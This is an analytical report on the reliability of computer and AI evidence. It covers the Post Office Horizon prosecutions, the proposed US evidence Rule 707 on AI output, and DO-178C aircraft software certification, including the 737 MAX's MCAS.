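One bug froze the screen when a subpostmaster confirmed a cash delivery. Each time the subpostmaster pressed Enter again, Horizon recorded another delivery. At the branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, it recorded an £8,000 delivery four times, leaving an apparent shortfall of £24,000. This was neither an obvious computer error nor a mistake in the data. The cause could be found from the audit data but not by counting the cash.

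The trial was about the system, so it did not establish how much of any particular subpostmaster's shortfall was false. The Court of Appeal examined individual convictions in 2021 and quashed 39 of the 42 in the main appeal, because the prosecutions had depended on Horizon and there was no independent evidence that money had gone missing. The other three appeals failed because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

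### Would a section 69 certificate have exposed the faults?

Section 69 probably would not have made a difference in most cases. Prosecutors could satisfy it with a certificate from someone in a responsible position in relation to the computer's operation, who only had to state that it was working properly to the best of their knowledge and belief. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, and said that prosecutors would rarely need a computer expert.

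Fujitsu's conduct also suggests that the certificate would have become a formality. Long after the repeal, its employees were still signing court statements in almost exactly the words of section 69. They declared that the system had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the information it held, and their statements revealed no bugs. Mr Justice Fraser noted that Fujitsu had used this standard wording in 2010, and that one of its witnesses used it again in his court.

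Cases involving Capture, an accounting program some branches used before Horizon, may be an even closer test of section 69, which was still in force when the program was in use in the 1990s. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Capture was wrong and ran on corrupted floppy disks. He put the number of Capture cases at fewer than 30, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The first was then going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. If those convictions were wrong, section 69 did not prevent them. But it is unclear how prosecutors met its requirements, or whether they had to when the defendant pleaded guilty.

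Section 69 might still have helped someone like Misra, who used an expert to contest the evidence. The judge could have required the person who signed the certificate to testify, and her lawyers could have asked which faults that person knew about and where Fujitsu recorded them. Without a convincing answer, the prosecution would have risked losing its Horizon evidence, whereas under the presumption, missing records hurt the defendant.

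### Proof for every device, or disclosure of known faults

The main argument against bringing back section 69 is the burden it would put on the courts. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister who handled the issue in the Lords, warned that a broad rule could bring them to a standstill, according to Parallel Parliament. She said criminal courts see computer evidence every day, including text messages, emails, driving-licence records, notes from doctors' surgeries and criminal records from the police computer. Requiring proof that a phone was working would achieve little when both sides agree that it sent the message.

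Bentham's Gaze supports a cheaper plan, in which disclosure happens in two stages. It would apply only when someone challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds and the evidence matters to the outcome. The party relying on the computer would first have to look for and hand over:

- records of known bugs, their effects and what staff did about them
- the security and other standards that staff followed
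- audit reports
- evidence that staff managed error reports and software changes properly
- evidence that the search was adequate and that reasonable steps were taken to rule out tampering

A closer examination would follow if these documents revealed poor management, a worrying number of bugs or a specific error that cast doubt on the evidence. According to the briefing, any well-run system already has such records, so producing them should not be expensive. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) records that the barrister Paul Marshall and eight colleagues sent the recommendations behind the plan to the Ministry of Justice in November 2020.

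This would have been much better than a certificate for the Horizon defendants, because the known error log is the first item on the list. But it would still depend on the system's owner searching honestly. A court might also decide that an unexplained shortfall is not a reasonable ground for a challenge, which would leave the defendant no better able to contest the evidence than before. A long log can come from bad software or from staff who record faults diligently, so the number of bugs is less useful than whether any recorded fault could have produced the disputed figure. The log also won't include bugs that nobody has noticed.

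The government has argued that the presumption was not the main problem. Its press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption made concealment much more effective. If the Post Office had had to prove that Horizon was reliable, hiding the error log would have left it with less evidence for its own case.

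### The debates of 2025 and 2026

The press release announced a 12-week call for evidence, opening on 21 January 2025, on how to define computer evidence and whether to treat text messages differently from software-generated figures. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for clear definitions, regular reviews and disclosure, according to New Law Journal's *Computers not flawless, says Law Society* (2025). PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, proposed three tiers of scrutiny, one each for rule-based systems, semi-automated tools and complex AI.

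By February 2026 the government had not announced a decision, and Baroness Chakrabarti tried to restore section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Levitt accepted that the presumption could be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants, and said the case for change was much stronger where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence. But she thought the amendment was too broad, and Chakrabarti withdrew it.

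Chakrabarti returned in March with a narrower version, whose text is in Parallel Parliament's record of that debate. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answered the objection about text messages. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, added that France, Germany and India all had stricter rules and that their courts had not ground to a halt. He relied on a short summary from the minister, which does not show how strictly judges in those countries apply the rules. Levitt preferred to change the courts' procedural rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment as well. Baroness Kidron, who had supported it, called the government's approach a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would make their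 case without proper access to the system.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the matter on 1 May. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The drafts deal with documents that combine people's statements with a computer's own output, a narrower subject than the presumption.

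Procedural rules may not be able to go much further. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, according to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026). The presumption about computers is also common law. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee signed at that meeting and which mostly came into force on 5 October, left the rules on hearsay unchanged. In September the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) was still marked as closed, with no published outcome, and the presumption that the courts applied to Horizon remained in place that autumn.

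## The draft US rule on AI output as evidence

Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party who offers a computer's output as evidence in a US federal court has to show that the system gives accurate results. This is easy to do, because the judge only has to decide that a reasonable jury could accept the claim. Rule 702 is much stricter, but it covers expert testimony. If an engineer bases an opinion on an AI program, the judge examines the program as part of the engineer's method. If a police officer types a question into the same program and reads the answer to the jury, Rule 702 may not apply, because the officer gives no expert opinion and the program is not a witness.

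The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program and has no idea how it works. Sometimes a party needs no witness, because Rule 902(13) accepts a written certificate about the process that produced an electronic record. The committee has a separate draft rule on whether a recording or document is genuine.

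### How courts handle AI output now

Capra, the committee's reporter, collected recent cases for the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman put an Apple AirTag, a tracking device, in an envelope addressed to her own home and tracked it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how an AirTag works, but she had tested it once on an envelope to her brother. The appeals court held that her testimony was enough under Rule 901(b)(9). One successful test is very weak evidence, since by the formula PCAST used for fingerprint examiners, the error rate could still be as high as 95%. This may not have mattered for a device as familiar as an AirTag, but the same low standard would apply to a program that nobody else had tried.

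A federal judge in New York was stricter in *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case. European police had intercepted messages from an encrypted phone service, and the defence said that officers had probably used AI to turn them into spreadsheets. The prosecution offered only a certificate that someone had copied the files from a storage device. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further evidence of their accuracy. Capra thought it risky to rely on the authenticity rules in this way, because they are not designed to test reliability.

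Courts already examine AI closely when an expert relies on it. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), the judge excluded the testimony of an expert who had valued patents using two programs. The expert could not explain how one program calculated its scores. He understood the other, but had given its inputs equal weight without good reason. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York state court rejected damages figures that an expert had cross-checked with Microsoft Copilot. The expert couldn't remember what he had asked Copilot, and when the court asked it the same question repeatedly, it gave a different figure each time.

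In support of Rule 707, Capra argues that an AI program shouldn't be exempt from this kind of examination just because no expert comes to court to defend it.

### From the 2025 text to the 2026 redraft

The Standing Committee, which supervises the federal rules committees, voted in June 2025 to publish a draft for comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The two-sentence text came out on 15 August and is reproduced in the Texas Law Review's *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. The first sentence applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same conclusion from a witness. The second exempted "simple scientific instruments".

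By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Capra prepared several new versions, and in May the committee chose one to study further.

| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | The product of "artificial intelligence", with a definition |
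| Reliability requirements | A cross-reference to Rule 702(a)–(d) | The same four requirements, written out |
| Need for an expert | Not mentioned | Ordinarily required, with an exception |
| Notice to the other side | Not mentioned | Required, in reasonable time |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that courts accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

Many commenters had complained that "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover emails and faxes. The new definition comes from a 2020 statute and covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. An ordinary accounting program such as Horizon would probably fall outside this definition, although its errors can be just as hard for a defendant to find.

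The redraft's most important change is that the party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence". In "exceptional circumstances", the judge may accept other proof that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

### What the draft note tells judges to consider

In a long explanatory note to the redraft, the committee says it expects judges to consider whether the system's training data represents the population involved in the case. A face-recognition program trained mostly on photographs of young adults, for example, might do badly with an elderly suspect. The committee also expects judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. The same condition applied to the engineer's beams and to PCAST's black-box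 studies of forensic examiners.

Another consideration is what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output. Good records let an opponent check the steps taken in the case at hand. The expert in *Weber* had no such record. However, reproducing an answer doesn't show that it is right, since a program can make the same mistake every time.

Under the note, a judge should also ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and outside evaluators can get access to it, for instance through research licences. The opponent should receive information about how and why the system works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. Most of the Horizon defendants lost because they lacked access. But the redraft makes access one factor for the judge to weigh, and the rule itself guarantees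 the opponent only notice. A judge could therefore admit the output of a system that the defendant had never been able to test.

The committee made the note stricter between November 2025 and May 2026. In November it tentatively agreed to say that the reliability requirements would be "difficult" and "sometimes impossible" to meet without expert testimony. By May it had written that this would "ordinarily be impossible". In the November version, the committee also suggested telling jurors not to assume that output was "reliable — or unreliable" because a machine had produced it. In the May version, it warns them only against assuming that the output is reliable.

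### Systems that nobody can explain

According to the note, when an AI system has developed in a way that leaves nobody able to explain how it reached a result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the output has failed to show that the method is reliable. The party may overcome this by using an expert to show how the developer trained the system, together with evidence, such as validation studies, that the system has a low error rate.

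Such systems are common, though the committee treats them as an occasional problem. A typical modern face-recognition program uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers. During training, the developer's software adjusts millions of the network's internal values until photographs of the same person produce similar lists. An engineer can explain this procedure, but usually can't say in any detail why the program found two particular faces similar. If judges applied the general rule strictly, they would exclude the output of most such programs, so admission would largely depend on the exception for validated systems.

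PCAST took much the same approach to fingerprint examiners. Unlike PCAST's approach, the committee's exception requires an expert as well as measured error rates, but the expert explains the training rather than the individual answer.

This fits awkwardly with the committee's statement elsewhere in the note that convincing validation tests might occasionally be enough without an expert. Together, the two passages suggest that a party can do without an expert only if the system is explainable. But when nobody can explain a system, an expert has the least to add about how it reached its answer, and validation tests matter most. The committee also gives no figure for a "low" error rate, which leaves judges to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable.

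### A face-recognition match under the redraft

In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), one of the cases in the agenda book, a man sued the St Louis police for arresting and jailing him largely because of a mistaken face-recognition match. The officers had no training in using the program, which had searched a database that consisted mostly of people of colour with traffic tickets. The court allowed his claim about the lack of training to proceed. Rule 707 would not have prevented the arrest, since it applies only to evidence that a party offers in court.

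In an invented example, a shop camera films a robbery. A police officer runs one frame through a program that searches a large database of photographs and returns a picture of the defendant. The prosecution wants the officer to tell the jury about the match. An expert who compared the faces would have to satisfy Rule 702, so Rule 707 applies. The prosecution must give the defence notice and then meet the four requirements.

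The match would clearly help the jury if it were reliable. For the second requirement, sufficient facts or data, the judge would look at the quality of the frame and at whose photographs are in the database. For reliable principles and methods, the judge would look at how the developer trained the program and how often it has been wrong in tests. The fourth requirement concerns what happened in this case. The officer may have cropped or brightened the frame, or lowered the similarity score required for the program to report a match. The officer can describe these choices but may not know which of them matter.

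Ordinarily the prosecution would need an expert to deal with all this. Suppose it asks the judge to accept validation studies instead. In searches for people who were not in the database, the program returned a false match 0.1% of the time with clear portraits and 5% of the time with poor camera frames. Suppose also that when the right person is in the database, the program finds him 90% of the time and never returns anyone else. The chance that the match is correct then depends heavily on whether the robber was likely to be in the database to begin with:

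| Chance that the robber's photograph is in the database | Match correct, at the 0.1% false-match rate | Match correct, at the 5% false-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 5% | 98% | 49% |

For the bottom right figure, the program finds the robber in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of searches and returns an innocent person in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. Slightly more than half of its matches are therefore wrong.

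If the frame is blurred, the judge should not let the prosecution rely on the 0.1% rate, because the note emphasizes similar circumstances and the study behind the rate used clear portraits. The database is easier to overlook. The note mentions training data, but those are the photographs the program learned from, not the ones it searches. A judge would have to assess the database under the general requirement of sufficient data, and a validation study would not show how likely this robber was to be in it.

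### An expert's explanation or validation tests

Capra offered the committee three options for experts. The first always required an expert to persuade the judge that the output was reliable. The second became the redraft. The third required an expert both to persuade the judge and to testify at trial, which would have made Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702.

The main argument for always requiring an expert is that lawyers can cross-examine a person. Under the redraft, an expert might satisfy the judge before trial and never testify to the jury. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee on the rule, understood the redraft to allow an expert's written statement in some cases. The jury might then hear about the face match only from the officer. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents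 companies and defence lawyers, asked whether anyone could meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to question. The committee shared the concern but responded only by suggesting that judges warn the jury that machines make mistakes.

Some commenters disagreed, arguing that unbiased validation tests can show that a system is reliable and that requiring an expert is unnecessarily strict. They added that future systems might validate themselves. Capra also thought experts might become less necessary as the technology develops.

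Validation tests deserve more weight than an explanation in judging how often a system is wrong, because a convincing explanation can accompany poor results, as it did in the forecasting tournament. But someone still has to decide whether the tests resemble the case. In the robbery example, an expert could tell the judge that the study used clear portraits, or an earlier version of the software. This seems a better reason to require an expert than the hope of explaining how the program recognised a face. It also suggests that the exception should apply mainly where the tests clearly resemble the case.

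### Whether a new rule is needed

The Justice Department would prefer not to have Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May that courts had not yet seen the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert. She said judges could already demand experts or other information under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. *Gogic* gives her some support. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that analyses them to infer relationships between people. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem had already arisen, especially in criminal cases.

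Another opponent, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argued that the published text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Parties may see a rule that sets conditions for admitting AI output without an expert as an invitation to offer it that way. If judges now usually insist on an expert, the 2025 text could have weakened that practice. But Roth pointed out that a judge can already admit an AI tool's conclusions through an ordinary witness without any Rule 702 examination. If so, Rule 707 would restrict what is now allowed. The redraft's presumption in favour of an expert answers much of the objection, but it would return if judges read "exceptional circumstances" broadly.

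There was also disagreement about borrowing from Rule 702. In *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a former chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section objected that AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. Testimony for a January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quoted a recommendation to write standards specifically for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt terms meant for human experts. Capra replied that courts would then apply different standards to the same program depending on whether an expert relied on it. The redraft copies Rule 702's requirements into the new rule, so judges don't have to look them up in Rule 702, but it keeps the terms meant for human experts.

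### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in an article forthcoming in the Harvard Law Review (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He thinks that the existing rules work well when an expert uses AI, but that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

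If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally exclude it, because witnesses generally can't repeat what someone else said outside court to prove that it was true. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, making them inadmissible unless they fell within an exception. He argues that the existing framework is surprisingly good at separating the AI evidence that courts should admit from the rest.

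The committee had concluded that hearsay law probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin considers hearsay law useful because it already deals with statements whose source is not in court. His proposal would also avoid the need for a new reliability test. But the hearsay exceptions developed for people, and several depend on the circumstances in which someone made a statement, such as in the routine records of a business, and not on how often such statements are right. A face-recognition program could produce thousands of routine records and still have a high error rate. Validation studies would fit better under the residual exception, Rule 807, which requires a statement to have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. Judges applying it to AI would face many of the same questions that the committee tried to answer in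 its note.

### Delay and doubt in 2026

On 7 May the committee decided not to send the redraft out for a second round of public comment, because members first wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers about how to define AI and how a party might prove that AI output is reliable. The changes were too large for the committee to adopt the rule without that second round. The Standing Committee took no action on the rule in June, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

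The committee held its symposium in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), reports that it opened with a panel on fabricated media. The delay matters because federal rules take years to adopt. Furman said in May that the committee's separate draft on fabricated evidence could not take effect before December 2028, even if the committee published it that summer. On the same timetable, a version of Rule 707 published in summer 2027 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

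The draft rule may not get that far. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. The obstacles included the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI.

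## Aircraft software certification

Rule 707 leaves judges to decide how low an error rate is low enough. Aviation regulators instead set a limit of about one occurrence per billion flight hours for a failure that would probably destroy a large passenger aircraft. Rushby gives one explanation for this limit. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, and regulators expect none of them ever to happen on that type, each can occur at most about once in a billion hours.

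Testing cannot show before an aircraft enters service that its software is as reliable as regulators require, so they rely heavily on evidence of how engineers developed and checked it.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which is the continuous version of the (1 − *p*)ⁿ that PCAST used for fingerprint examiners. Setting that chance at 5% again gives the 95% upper bound after t hours without a failure:

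e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t

To lower the bound to one in a billion, the engineers need three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would still take a thousand years. Estimates of how far driverless cars must drive to prove their safety use similar arithmetic.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the test inputs resemble those in flight, that someone notices every failure, and that nobody changes the software. Engineers who fix a fault have to start counting again, because the fix may have introduced a new one.

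Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explained that a program handles each input either correctly or incorrectly, but its failures are unpredictable because its inputs are. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure, and ten copies running at once would take 114,155 years to produce one.

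They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to record how quickly a program improves as engineers remove bugs and extend the trend. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's chance of failure per input to about 0.0008. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so separate teams can make mistakes on the same ones, just as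 a smudged print can mislead two fingerprint examiners. Testing can't rule out these joint failures either, because a century of testing would probably miss one that happens once in 10 million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean run. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

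t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is 50%, and the chance that it will run a further million is about 0.1%. Anyone who wants to be confident of a million failure-free hours after such a short test must have been nearly that confident before it.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that even a good development method's track record usually can't justify that confidence. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. Even this figure assumes that the new system resembles the old ones and that the old ones have run long enough to show that they succeeded. Combining a good track record with a long test without failures helps,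 but not nearly enough to reach one in a billion.

Some kinds of software are exceptions. By Butler and Finelli's figures, engineers would need about 16 months to test a program that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs every second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had turned their earlier argument into a fixed limit for all software. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that engineers then had to worry more about whether the simulator and the program checking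 the answers were right.

### What DO-178C requires

The main standard for software on commercial aircraft is DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE developed it to update DO-178B, which dates from 1992. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to satisfy their rules. They approve only complete aircraft or engines, never software by itself, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems.

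Engineers first work out what could happen if each function of the aircraft failed. The worst effect sets the software's assurance level, which determines how many of the standard's objectives the developers must meet. The objective counts below come from Holloway's 2013 NASA paper, *Making the Implicit Explicit*.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Rate allowed per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show that rate | Objectives |
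|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion (340,000 years) | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) | 63 |
| D | Minor | | | 26 |
| E | No effect | | | 0 |

The aircraft regulations set the allowed rates, which apply to failure of the function. DO-178C does not require developers to show that their software meets them. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, although its allowed rate is 100 times lower. Level A also requires people independent of the developers to do more of the checks.

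An invented example shows how the objectives fit together. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forwards, and unlocking them in flight could be catastrophic. The system requirement is therefore that they never unlock in flight, and the software that controls them is Level A.

The developers turn this into a more detailed software requirement that the reversers unlock only if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the left or right wheel sensor indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. A reviewer checks that the software requirement complies with the system requirement, and the developers record a trace between the two. They then write a detailed design, which might specify how often the program reads the sensors. If the design adds a requirement that does not come from the system requirements, the developers must send that requirement back to the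 safety engineers. A programmer writes the code, and someone else checks it against the design. Each part of the code must trace back to a requirement.

Testers then write tests from the requirements and run them on the finished program, including tests with abnormal inputs. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways, which takes two tests for the decision to unlock. At Level A, they must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

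| Lever pulled | Left sensor reports ground | Right sensor reports ground | Unlock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in the lever, the first and third only in the left sensor, and the last two only in the right sensor.

Coverage can also expose code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer has left in a shortcut that unlocks the reversers for maintenance. Tests written from the requirements will never run it, so the coverage report will show a gap. Rushby points out that finding such code is one of several purposes of the Level A coverage objective. Another is to force developers to write requirements nearly as detailed as the code. Because the standard doesn't state these purposes, a proposed replacement for the objective could easily serve one and miss the others.

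DO-178C therefore combines all three kinds of inspection. The tests check the result, the reviews and traces check the steps, and the objectives on planning and managing changes concern the method. One kind can sometimes replace another. For example, developers usually don't have to prove that their compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, is trustworthy, because they test what it produces. To skip some of those tests, they would have to put the compiler itself through a demanding approval process.

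All these checks could still miss a mistake in the requirement for the reversers. If one wheel sensor sticks and reports "ground" in flight, pulling the lever will unlock the reversers. The code correctly implements the word "or" in the requirement, every test passes, and coverage is complete. The safety engineers or the reviewer who compared the software requirement with the system requirement might have noticed the mistake, but more tests of the code against the same requirement would not reveal it.

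### The safety record and what might explain it

In 2011, Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying much safer. Systems that warn pilots of approaching ground had nearly eliminated crashes in which a disoriented crew flew a working aircraft into terrain. Such crashes had once caused half of all aviation deaths.

That is good evidence that the whole system of aircraft safety works, but weaker evidence for DO-178B in particular. Rushby lists several other possible explanations. Investigators study every accident and incident, and regulators use what they learn. Passenger aircraft resemble one another and change slowly, so a general standard suits them. A small number of experienced companies write most of the software, and Boeing and Airbus supervise their suppliers closely. Engineers employed by the manufacturers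 do much of the FAA's oversight. They have a conflict of interest, but they may know the software better than an outsider would. Rushby worried that some of these advantages were disappearing as companies outsourced more software to contractors without the same safety culture.

It is also unclear why more checks for correctness should produce a lower failure rate. Rushby's answer, building on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, is to ask how likely it is that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a dangerous way. Then:

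chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that imperfect software fails

More reviews and tests can make software more likely to be perfect, even if they don't measure its failure rate. From one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software, Rushby roughly estimated a failure rate of about one in 10 million hours, or worse. If extensive testing of the whole aircraft keeps the chance that imperfect software fails in a given hour below 1 in 1,000, the chance that Level A software is imperfect could be about 1 in 10,000. That would be impressive, but much of the software's safety would then depend on tests that DO-178B doesn't count.

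In *Software safety* (2010), Habli, Hawkins and Kelly of the University of York argued that there is a large gap between showing that developers followed a good process and showing that a safety function fails less often than the allowed rate. DO-178B itself stated that meeting a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software." Habli and his colleagues also cited a 2001 assessment by John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive.

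Habli and colleagues wanted developers to argue explicitly how the evidence supports each safety function. For the reversers, developers would list every way the reversers could unlock in flight, such as a stuck sensor, and explain what rules each one out. But a written argument can still be a bad one. Rushby mentions a British military Nimrod that crashed in 2006, after which an independent review found the aircraft's safety argument worthless.

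Littlewood and Strigini objected that DO-178B stated that nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate and then allowed "some other, insufficient method of certification". In 2011 they complained that some people were using their argument to defend the standard, on the grounds that nothing better was possible. They thought that following recommended practices was reasonable, but that the industry had collected very little evidence of how well those practices worked. For instance, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had proved true of a program later turned out to be false.

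NASA and the FAA set out in September 2012 to write out the standard's unstated argument. Holloway, who worked on the project, sorted the 71 objectives for Level A into 21 that provide direct evidence of whether the software is correct, 36 that increase confidence in that evidence and 14 that provide context. Structural coverage belongs to the second group, because a program can be correct even if the tests never ran some of its code.

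For Level D, the simplest case, Holloway's draft argument has two main parts, that the software requirements satisfy the system requirements and that the finished program satisfies the software requirements. The software is therefore safe only if the system requirements are right, and safety engineers check those under other standards. Rushby had already found that requirements were the weak point, since incident reports and anecdotal evidence suggested that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors.

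### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes soon showed how dangerous a bad requirement could be. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, false readings from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

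MCAS did what Boeing had specified. In its safety assessment, Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface that MCAS controls, without simulating the failed sensor. In the real flights, the failed sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots had several apparent problems to handle at once.

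More tests of the MCAS code against its requirements would have confirmed the same behaviour. A simulator session that began with a failed sensor would have been far more useful, because it would have tested whether the crew could keep the aircraft flying. Boeing could still have checked the result, but it needed to check it against that goal. The hazard rating also affects how much scrutiny software gets, so a mistake in the safety assessment can weaken later checks.

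The MAX also had a fault of the kind DO-178C is meant to prevent. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every aircraft when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing engineers noticed this in 2017, after deliveries had begun, though tracing and testing should have caught it earlier.

Rushby had suggested protecting against bad requirements with a simple, separate program that monitors a basic safety condition and makes other systems ignore a function that violates it. Engineers can be more confident that a very simple program has no faults. However, a monitor that relied on the same failed sensor as MCAS might not have helped. Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act.

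### Machine-learned components

Suppose a company trains a neural network to find runways in camera images. The company can trace the requirement "find the runway" to the network as a whole, but not to any of the millions of numbers inside it. Nobody wrote those numbers to satisfy a particular requirement, so a reviewer can't check them line by line. Structural coverage doesn't help, because every image exercises all of a network's artificial neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

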